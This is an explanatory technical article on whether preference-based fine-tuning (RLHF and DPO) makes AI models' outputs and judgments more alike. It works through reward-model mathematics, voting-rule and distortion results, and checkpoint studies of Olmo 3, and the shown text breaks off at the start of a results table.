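# Does preference-based fine-tuning make AI models' judgment and aesthetic taste more alike?

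## How models are trained on preferences, and what that could narrow

Preference-based fine-tuning trains an AI model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and training then shifts the model toward outputs like the ones picked. Developers use it on most chat assistants and many image generators, after much longer training on text or pictures collected from the web.

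Since 2022, users and researchers have complained that preference-based fine-tuning makes models bland and alike. This complaint combines three claims: that outputs become less varied, that they narrow toward what people generally agree on, and that preference-based fine-tuning is the cause. Evidence for one claim may not settle the other two. For example, a model that answers nearly every request for a random number with 97 has lost variety, but people don't generally agree on 97.

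### From base model to finished poem

A model that answers requests such as "Write me a short poem about a goldfish" (an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which uses it for a different purpose) starts out as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and the probability p(x) of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training minimises a loss, the average of −log p(x) over a large collection of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this amounts to pulling the model's distribution over texts toward that of the collection. If one goldfish poem in fifty is a haiku, the loss is lowest when the model gives haiku about a fiftieth of the probability. Matching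 the collection this closely also makes a base model awkward to use. After the goldfish request it may write a poem or nine more homework assignments, because web pages continue such text in both ways.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, so that it responds to a request for a poem with a poem. SFT can already reduce variety if the examples come from few sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an openly documented model family, describes about 2.3 million SFT examples for the reasoning version. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the answers in those examples.

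Developers next collect preference data by having the SFT model write two goldfish poems and a rater pick one. Some interfaces also let the rater say how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. The winning poem only has to beat the other one, so it may not be good. Lambert lists several rater biases that affect the data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and answers that agree with the rater. Preferences about images can be collected the same way. The image generator Midjourney shows several images per request and uses the customer's selection as training data.

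From these records developers train a reward model, which gives each response to a request a single score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, is that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two poems. A lead of one point means A should win 73% of the time. Suppose six raters in ten prefer a rhymed goldfish poem to an unrhymed one. The fitted lead of the rhymed poem is then about 0.41, and the other four raters survive only in the smallness of that number.

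Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model against those scores. The model writes a poem, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring poems more probable. The quantity to maximise, as given by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, is

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ SFT model)

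Here x is the request, y is the response and RM is the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model it started from. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. In theory, the best attainable model is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The score depends only on one request and one poem, so a poem gets the same score however many times the model has produced it. Nothing in the formula directly rewards variety, and only the KL term discourages the model from concentrating its probability on a few high-scoring poems. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. It also treats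 each pair separately, raising the probability of the chosen poem relative to the rejected one.

### Who does the preferring

The rater is now often a model judge, a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade outputs. Developers use model judges mainly because of cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and a comparison by a strong model less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale use. In it, a model reads two answers alongside a written principle and picks the one that is better and fits the principle more closely. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels the reverse. Model labels are more worrying for variety, because bias, unlike noise, does not average out over many comparisons. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive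 advantage, and nobody outside them knows the proportions of human and model labels used to train the newest models.

The proportions of Olmo 3's preference data are public. For the reasoning version, each of the 200,000 preference pairs sets an answer from a large Qwen model against one from a far smaller Qwen model, and the larger model's answer always wins, with no judge comparing the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the chat version used 125,000 pairs made the same way, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 from synthetic multi-turn conversations. So if Olmo 3's goldfish poems narrow during DPO, the direction comes from Qwen and GPT-4.1, and human consensus affects it only to the extent that those models already reflect it.

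### Four meanings of "homogenize"

Lambert prints two poems about goldfish by the same OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, one of which follows an extra rule that every sentence start with the letter g. He uses them to show that developers can automatically build a preference pair from a response that follows a rule and one that ignores it. Despite the extra rule, both poems are eight lines of rhymed couplets, and both end by rhyming "roam" with "home".

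Two samples are an anecdote. They are a useful one, though, because a reader could take them as a sign of four different things.

A model may repeat itself, or it may write much the same poem as any other current model would. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) calls the first intra-model repetition and measures it by giving one model the same open-ended request 50 times. The second is cross-model similarity. Either can easily occur without the other. If one model always answered with the same sonnet about captivity and another always answered with the same haiku about orange light, each would repeat itself completely, but their poems would not resemble each other. If two models both drew at random from the same hundred poems, each would be varied, but no reader could tell which was which. Something like the first case seems to be happening in practice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional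 Lens* (2026) applied 25 metrics to models from 2024 to 2026 and found that repetition within models rose on most of them, while differences between models widened in wording, conversational conventions and the finer points of content.

A third possibility is that the model's judgment has narrowed, both in its opinions and in its assessments of quality, so that it would also mark down an unrhymed goldfish poem by somebody else. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) counts the left-leaning political answers of fine-tuned models as homogenization in this sense. Judgment and writing style can narrow independently, so a model that writes a hundred different poems could still grade all poems by one fixed standard.

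Last, outputs may be drifting toward one aesthetic. The writer Gwern Branwen's essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gives as examples "ChatGPTese", "the Midjourney look" and models that refuse to write unrhymed verse. A shared style is little evidence of how much outputs vary within it. Cheerful rhymed couplets can cover an enormous range of subjects, while a model stuck on 97 repeats itself without having any particular style.

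Each of these also needs a baseline, because a set of poems can only be narrow compared with something else. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adopts the term "generative monoculture" for outputs less diverse than the training data available for the task. Other researchers compare a model with its base model, its supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version, or human writers. To attribute narrowing to the preference stage, researchers need to compare the same model just before and just after that stage.

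### Measures of variety

Embedding similarity is the most common measure. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. "The goldfish circles its bowl" and "a small orange fish swims round the glass" would score high though they share almost no words. The measure has two known weaknesses. First, any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that a similarity threshold is not a measurement until someone establishes how high genuinely different ideas would score. Second, embeddings miss much of what readers notice. In the human study in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, perceived similarity depended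 on both content and form, but embeddings of whole responses captured content only partly and form hardly at all, which is a serious limitation for studying style.

The Vendi score turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. It divides the similarity matrix by the number of outputs, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. Sixteen identical poems score 1, sixteen wholly unlike poems score 16, and four wholly unlike poems repeated four times each score 4. Thirteen copies of one poem plus three unrelated ones score only about 2, because rare poems add little to the score.

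Lexical diversity measures only wording, as the share of words or short word sequences that are distinct. "Round and round and round" has five words, two of them distinct, so it scores 0.4. Researchers usually correct for length, because longer texts repeat more words. A high score does not mean the content is varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found stories whose wording grew more varied over post-training while their meanings converged.

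The natural measure for verdicts is the Shannon entropy of the ratings, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of ratings at each point of the scale. If a judge gives every poem a 4 out of 5, the entropy is 0 bits. If it uses all five marks equally often, the entropy is 2.32 bits. The entropy is 1 bit whether a judge gives half 3s and half 4s or half 1s and half 5s, because entropy measures how evenly the marks are spread but not how far apart they are.

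### Three senses of calibration to users

Whether narrowing does harm depends on calibration to users, meaning how well a model's scores or outputs match what people want. If everyone wants the same goldfish poem, a model that always writes it serves them well. (Machine-learning papers also use "calibration" for a different thing, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.) Researchers can check calibration to users in three ways: on average, across the spread of opinion, and for one person.

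Suppose a hundred readers rate an unrhymed goldfish poem, and fifty give it 1 while fifty give it 5. A model that predicts 3 for everyone matches the average rating but not the spread, and it is off by two points for each reader. A second model predicts 1 or 5 at random, with equal probability. It matches both the average and the spread, but its average error is still two points, because for any given reader it is right half the time and four points off the other half. A third model, fitted to one reader who gave the poem a 5, always predicts 5, which is accurate for her but useless as a summary of the group.

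Training toward a single score per response can easily produce a homogeneous model, and a developer who checks only averages will not see the problem. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* makes a similar point about values, noting that where people differ, a homogeneous model's outputs inevitably fall in one part of the range. Matching the spread of people's preferences is a real improvement for someone simulating a survey, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted free verse and was given couplets at random.

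### The first observations and the first controlled study

The discussion began on a web forum in November 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus, then working with the AI safety company Conjecture, posted *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The title borrows a term for image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture. In a language model, mode collapse means that a few responses get nearly all the probability. Janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with the older base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, and often assigned more than 99% probability to the next token. When asked for a random integer up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The stock answer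 remained when sampling was made moderately more random, and the text became incoherent at high settings.

Janus had attributed all this to RLHF, including in the original title. After several sources reported that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, Janus added a correction, remarking that months of conversation with dozens of people had not revealed the mistake. A reply from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explained that OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on samples that people had rated highly. The reply also reported that text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, showed no fixation on 97 and no consistent loss of entropy across four prompts. One commenter objected that poems from text-davinci-003 all read like greeting cards, and that the entropy of the next token could not show this because a model may have many possible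 wordings that all lead to the same result. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to Janus's random numbers, which are one token long. Neither side could settle the cause, because the OpenAI models differed in more than one respect and the company had published few details.

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF in a controlled experiment. They used SFT to train LLaMA, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used it for RLHF, with β set to 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied, both in wording and as measured by embedding similarity. A third measure, which counts how often one summary contradicts or implies another, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4,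 standing in for human raters, preferred the RLHF model's summaries.

They also compared summaries across posts, taking one from each. RLHF again lowered variety, though by much less. To test whether the reward model was responsible, they drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without any reinforcement learning. On the wording and embedding measures, these summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output. The reward model alone therefore cannot account for the drop, and something in the reinforcement learning contributes to it.

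This was far better evidence than anything before it that preference training can reduce variety, because the two models differed only in that stage. It covers less ground than later papers tend to imply when they cite it. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instruction following, which would include a request for a goldfish poem. They suspected this was because their measures were designed for outputs of about a sentence and the RLHF model's answers were longer. They also didn't test whether the summaries had moved toward anything people agree on. Raising β should keep the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model, but it unexpectedly reduced both performance and the variety of summaries for each post.

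## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

Kirk and colleagues found that variety fell during RLHF, but one set of training runs cannot show whether the fall was specific to those runs or a consequence of the objective. Because the objective has an exact solution, we can write down the best attainable model and compare its variety with the starting model's.

### Deriving the best attainable model

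Fix one request, such as the one for a goldfish poem. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, p(y) the trained model's probability for it, and r(y) the reward model's score. (The starting model is usually the SFT model, though many theoretical papers call it the base model.) RLHF looks for the p that maximises

J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

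The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Now define a new distribution,

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total of p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the p₀ terms cancel and leave

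J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

The term β log Z is the same for every p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p\* is the one best model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to describe reinforcement learning as training toward a fixed target, p\*. DPO has the same optimum.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

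p\*(A) / p\*(B) = p₀(A) / p₀(B) · e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

How often A appears relative to B depends on how often the starting model produced each one and on the gap between their scores divided by β. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 can have different effects in two papers if one of them rescales its scores. The worked examples below use scores from the Bradley–Terry fit without rescaling.

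### Amplifying a majority

Suppose again that six raters in ten prefer a rhymed goldfish poem to an unrhymed one, and that the starting model writes both equally often. The rhymed poem's lead of 0.41 is the logarithm of 1.5, the odds of 60 to 40, so the trained model's odds of writing a rhymed poem are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 it writes a rhymed poem 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and 98% of its poems rhyme. The trained model would write both equally often at that β only if the starting model wrote unrhymed poems about 58 times as often as rhymed ones.

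Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove more generally that if a share q of raters prefers y to its alternative, the optimum gives y a probability proportional to p₀(y) · q^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to between the tenth and the hundredth power. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already called the extreme case "preference collapse".

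The formula also works for more than two responses if q is the share of people who like a response best and preferences follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among many options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which four answers get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the model is equally likely to give each answer before training and β = 0.1, the formula gives the 55% answer a probability above 99.99%.

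They also argue that training would wipe out variation nobody cares about, such as the choice between two synonyms. The formula supports this only in part, and mainly when β is low. If raters split exactly evenly, the two words score the same and the starting model's proportions survive at any β. If raters split 51 to 49, the trained model splits about 98 to 2 at β = 0.01, the low end of the usual range, but only about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, the high end.

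Amplification can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. When raters dissent by mistake, amplifying the majority preference works like taking a vote and produces a better model. Whether 98% rhyme is a loss depends on whether the four in ten raters who dissented had a real preference or made a mistake.

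Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the same formula as proof that the penalty prevents collapse. Both start from the fact that the penalty has two parts, one that rewards entropy (a spread-out distribution) and one that rewards responses that are likely under the starting model. The penalty is the only term in the objective that supports variety, but in the proof, preventing collapse only requires every response to have a probability above zero. A response with a probability of 0.0001% meets that requirement, yet a user would have to ask about a million times to see the minority's poem once. Slocum and colleagues' more useful point is that a single coefficient, β, controls both parts. A developer who raises β to get more variety also ties the model more tightly to its starting point, which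 is why their training method weights the two parts separately.

### When the target itself lacks variety

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that under common settings, even perfectly successful training would produce a narrow model, because p\* is narrow. Researchers often attribute mode collapse instead to poor optimization or too little exploration of alternatives.

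One reason is the exponential in the formula. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the optimum makes the higher-scoring response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so in practice the lower-scoring one would never appear.

The other reason is that when two responses have the same score, the formula keeps their relative frequency the same as in the starting model. Ties are normal in training on mathematics problems, where every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores 0. If the starting model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the best attainable model does too, whatever the value of β.

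The tie result describes variety that the starting model already lacked. GX-Chen and colleagues count a model as diverse only if it gives every high-scoring response high probability, which is a stricter test than whether preference training removed existing variety. Their result is mildly reassuring in the goldfish example. Training narrows the traits that affect the score, so if raters prefer rhyme and the fish's name doesn't change the reward model's score, the best attainable model writes almost nothing but rhymed poems and keeps the starting model's full range of names.

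The reassurance weakens when the reward model is a neural network, because it will rarely give two poems exactly the same score. At a low β, an accidental gap of 0.1 between the scores for "Finn" and "Goldie" is enough to make the model almost always choose the same name, even though no rater expressed a preference between them. The outputs would then vary little without matching any preference people share, much like those of a model that answers 97 when asked for a random number.

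When responses differ in both score and starting probability, β determines which difference matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues work through a small example in which a familiar response scores 0.75 and a rarer one scores 1.0, with the familiar one nearly seven times as likely at the start. At the optimum, the familiar response is more likely when β is above about 0.13, and the rarer one is more likely when β is below it. A developer who chooses β is therefore partly choosing between the responses the starting model was most likely to give and those the reward model scores highest, and either choice can produce a narrow range of responses.

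GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the two distributions in the KL term does not guarantee variety in this setting. Some researchers have hoped it would preserve variety, because the swapped version, called forward KL, has a reputation for covering all the peaks of a distribution. The swap changes the optimum to β · p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly larger than the highest score, and with a small β this also concentrates on the top-scoring responses. In theory, changing the scores does work. If one good response starts out rarer than another, adding β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is to its score makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

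### Selecting a compromise

In the rhyme example, the model produces what most raters like best, but does so far too often. Aggregating raters' preferences can also favour a response that no rater likes best.

Suppose readers fall into three groups of equal size. One likes haiku best, one likes ballads best and one likes prose poems best. Each group ranks plain rhymed couplets second and likes neither of the other two forms. When readers compare couplets with haiku, the haiku group picks haiku and the other two groups pick couplets, so couplets win two to one. Couplets beat ballads and prose poems by the same margin. Haiku and ballads tie, because one group prefers each and the third is indifferent.

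The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly if couplets score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than each other form. If a model starts out writing all four forms equally often, training it at β = 0.1 makes couplets 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as each other form. Couplets then make up 1,024/1,027, or 99.7%, of its output.

| KL coefficient β | Share of rhymed poems (favourite of 60% of raters) | Share of couplets (nobody's favourite) |
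|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.7% |

At β = 0.1 the two cases look alike, but they differ at β = 1. The share of rhymed poems then matches the share of raters who want them, while couplets still make up 40% of the output even though no reader would have chosen them first. Raising β can correct the exaggeration of a majority but can't fully correct the choice of a compromise, because the reward model has already reduced three rankings to one score per poem. The many-response formula from Slocum and colleagues does not cover this case either, because it would require 40% of readers to like couplets best.

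The complaint that tuned models are bland fits better with training that favours a compromise between people's tastes than with training that amplifies the majority's favourite. A compromise wins because people who want different things all find it acceptable. A majority's favourite can be strange or vivid, so a model that amplified it could be one-sided without being dull.

Whether the compromise is a good outcome depends on how much readers value couplets. Suppose each reader values her own form at 1 and the two she has no use for at 0. Giving everyone haiku would then average 0.33. Giving everyone couplets is far better than that if readers value couplets at 0.9, and far worse if they value them at 0.1. Readers' comparisons are identical in both cases, so the reward model cannot distinguish them.

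### Preference learning as a voting rule

The couplet example is an instance of a general theorem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as which group the rater belongs to. It proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each response by its average chance of beating another. Couplets win 67% of their comparisons with other forms, while haiku, ballads and prose poems each win 44%.

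Borda count and average satisfaction generally rank responses the same way if disagreement about a response is random noise with the same distribution for every response. The rankings diverge when some responses are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count in effect averages the percentile at which each person places a response, so it discounts strong feelings in either direction.

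Their simulation shows how this affects divisive options. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, but above 0.8 half the people valued it at twice its number and the other half at nothing. The option at 0.9 therefore has an average value of 0.9, higher than that of the option at 0.79. But it wins only 50% of its comparisons, while the option at 0.79 wins 89%, so the Borda count ranks it lower. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda count rather than the average values. This is one of the more discouraging results for anyone hoping that a model will learn a distinctive taste, because work that some people love and others dislike is at a disadvantage even when its average appeal is higher.

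Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with more serious stakes than poems, a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Its customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of raters prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, then under the formula, with β = 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained model mentions it in about one answer in a million, however much the other 20% need it. They also note that discounting strong feelings has an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

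Better statistical methods would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns a single ranking from such comparisons can always order the options by average utility, because the comparisons contain too little information about how much people care.

### How much satisfaction can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted model could give users, divided by the average utility of the model that training produces, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no average utility is lost. Each user assigns responses utilities between 0 and 1 and compares them with some randomness, following her own Bradley–Terry model. A sharpness parameter s sets how reliably she picks the response she prefers. (The paper's symbol for it is β, but it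 is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) At s = 5, she picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the possible satisfaction. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority adores one response and everyone else mildly prefers any other response. With the right group sizes, every response wins half of its comparisons. Nobody can then tell from the data which response the minority adores, although it has by far the highest average utility.

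Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. Instead of scoring responses individually, it looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average. RLHF and DPO can do worse. If there is no restriction on how far the model may move from its starting point, their distortion is at most the square of the best possible figure, or about 6.4 at s = 5. With such a restriction, their distortion can grow exponentially in s.

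In the example behind the exponential result, preference training favours the taste of a few users, contrary to the usual account that it favours the majority's. There are three poems, a, b and c. Most users love c, slightly like a and see nothing in b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, but the starting model almost never writes c, and the KL limit stops it from learning to write c often. Poems a and b both lose to c nearly every time, but b loses very slightly less often because a few users love it, so the reward model scores b above a. RLHF then trains the model to write b almost every time. If s is 10 and comparisons with c sufficiently outnumber the rest, a minority of one user in 6,000 is enough for this to happen, even though the average utility of poem a is then about 600 times that of b.

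A model that always wrote b would lose nearly all its variety and move away from what most people want. So the mathematics does not support the claim that preference training always narrows toward a consensus. The example depends on raters comparing responses that the model seldom writes. That condition is realistic, since the preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from other models' answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the pairs come from the starting model's own outputs.

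Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to typical distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured satisfaction with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, far below the worst-case bounds, though four coffees are far fewer options than all the possible answers to a request.

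Brodkey and colleagues also tried a method that can give different groups different responses. The figure for the worst-served group fell to 1.08, so much of the loss in that experiment came from giving everyone the same mix. For the three groups of poetry readers, any fixed mix of haiku, ballads and prose poems gives an average value of 0.33, while a model that has each reader's group label can give everyone a value of 1. However, Brodkey and colleagues prove that the original worst-case limit still applies if the labels carry no information about taste.

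### A preference for the familiar

All these results assume that raters' judgments accurately reflect what they value. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that these judgments favor familiar text. It cites psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do the same when comparing responses, preference data will contain this typicality bias.

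The paper models the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = u(y) + α · log p₀(y)

Here u(y) is the response's true utility, and the starting model's probability stands in for how typical the text is. A positive α means that raters favour typical text among responses of equal quality. Putting this reward into the formula for the best attainable model gives

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(u(y)/β) · e^((α/β) · log p₀(y)) = p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(u(y)/β)

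The bias raises the starting model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. Suppose two goldfish poems are equally good and the starting model writes one twice as often as the other. Without the bias, the ratio stays at 2, but with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the ratio rises to about 104.

This mechanism can operate even if all raters agree, because a mild liking for the familiar that they all share would still break every tie in favour of what the starting model already tended to write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more data would not help, because even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce the bias. The bias could also make models from different developers more alike. Base models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so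 if the same goldfish poem is the most typical one for each of them, the bias pushes them all toward it.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using that of GLM 4.5.

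The main weakness of the test is that correctness is only part of quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and organisation, and a language model may well assign the clearer answer a higher probability. Raters who rewarded clear writing would then produce a positive α even if they had no preference for familiarity itself. This weakness matters most for creative writing, where correctness barely applies and the paper expects the bias to do the most harm.

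The units are also a problem, because the test used log-likelihood per token while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If the estimated α applies to the per-token average, the exponent for a response of N tokens is 1 + α/(βN). For a 60-token poem at β = 0.1, that is about 1.1 instead of 6.7, so there would still be sharpening, but only slight.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests another source of such a link. Reward models may learn to favour the recognisable style of the model families that supplied much of the preference data, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Such a reward model would give higher scores to text to which those families assign high probability, whether or not people have a general taste for typical text. Llama and GLM come from different developers but give similar estimates, which is some evidence against explaining the link by a quirk of one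 family, but not against explaining it by a style that many models share.

The HelpSteer result is therefore decent evidence that raters favour text to which a base model assigns high probability. It is weaker evidence that they favour this text because it is familiar, and it does not measure how much of the narrowing in finished models this bias explains.

### What the theory leaves out

The formula for p\* describes the model that training would produce if it ran to convergence, but developers usually stop earlier. They run a limited number of training steps and often choose an early checkpoint because later ones get worse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examines checkpoints saved while models were trained toward one side of a disagreement over cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The favoured side became more dominant by default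 as training went on, and when regularization toward the starting model was weaker. Two models with the same preference data and the same β can therefore differ in variety because one trained for longer.

Dierking and colleagues saw the same dominance under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it appeared within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. SFT on one-sided examples involves no comparisons or reward model, so a one-sided model is not by itself a sign of preference training.

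How training reaches the optimum can also matter. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training that maximises the average score with no KL penalty. In their equation, how fast one response gains on another depends on each response's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its score minus the current average. Suppose poems A and B both score 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and all other poems score 0. The average is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B, so A's lead over B grows only because A was already more common, even though both poems score the same.

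Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularization, but their equation doesn't support so strong a claim. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the probabilities of A and B at 5 to 3. If every poem had the same score, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change. Their experiments do show that the feedback loop can overcome weaker regularization. On a small grid with four equally rewarding regions, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus still put most of its probability on one region.

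β is also not always fixed. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β up or down by at most 2% per step to stay near it. A more recent run trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on automatically checkable rewards with β = 0. In theory, a model trained without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. In this run, the reward rose, while the distance from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

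Developers may also collect new comparisons from the trained model and train it again. If they instead reuse the same scores and take the trained model as the new starting point, the exponents add, so two full rounds at β = 0.1 narrow the model as much as one round at β = 0.05. New comparisons make the outcome harder to predict. Once a model writes almost nothing but couplets, raters mostly compare couplets with couplets, and the scores will reflect finer differences among them.

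These gaps may explain why Kirk and colleagues got less variety when they raised β, the opposite of what the formula would suggest. Their runs may have stopped well short of the optimum, or staying close in KL divergence may not have preserved the kinds of variety they measured.

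## Comparing training stages to find where variety is lost

The theory compares a trained model with the model it started from, so it doesn't show how much variety the starting model had already lost. Researchers can measure this when a developer releases a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. They give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample many outputs and look for the stage where variety falls.

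### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of variety to different stages, some to DPO in story writing and others to SFT in reasoning. According to Karouzos and colleagues, none had separated the effects of the training method from those of the training data. Olmo 3 lets researchers partly separate them because the Allen Institute trained three lines of models from one base model.

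The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through SFT on answers from two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a maths answer is right. The Instruct line answers directly. It started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and went through further SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

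Each checkpoint produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues used four measures: lexical diversity, the Vendi score, how much outputs contradict one another, and semantic diversity, which is one minus the average embedding similarity over all pairs of outputs. For the Think line, they compared only the final answers. The table gives changes in semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

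| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
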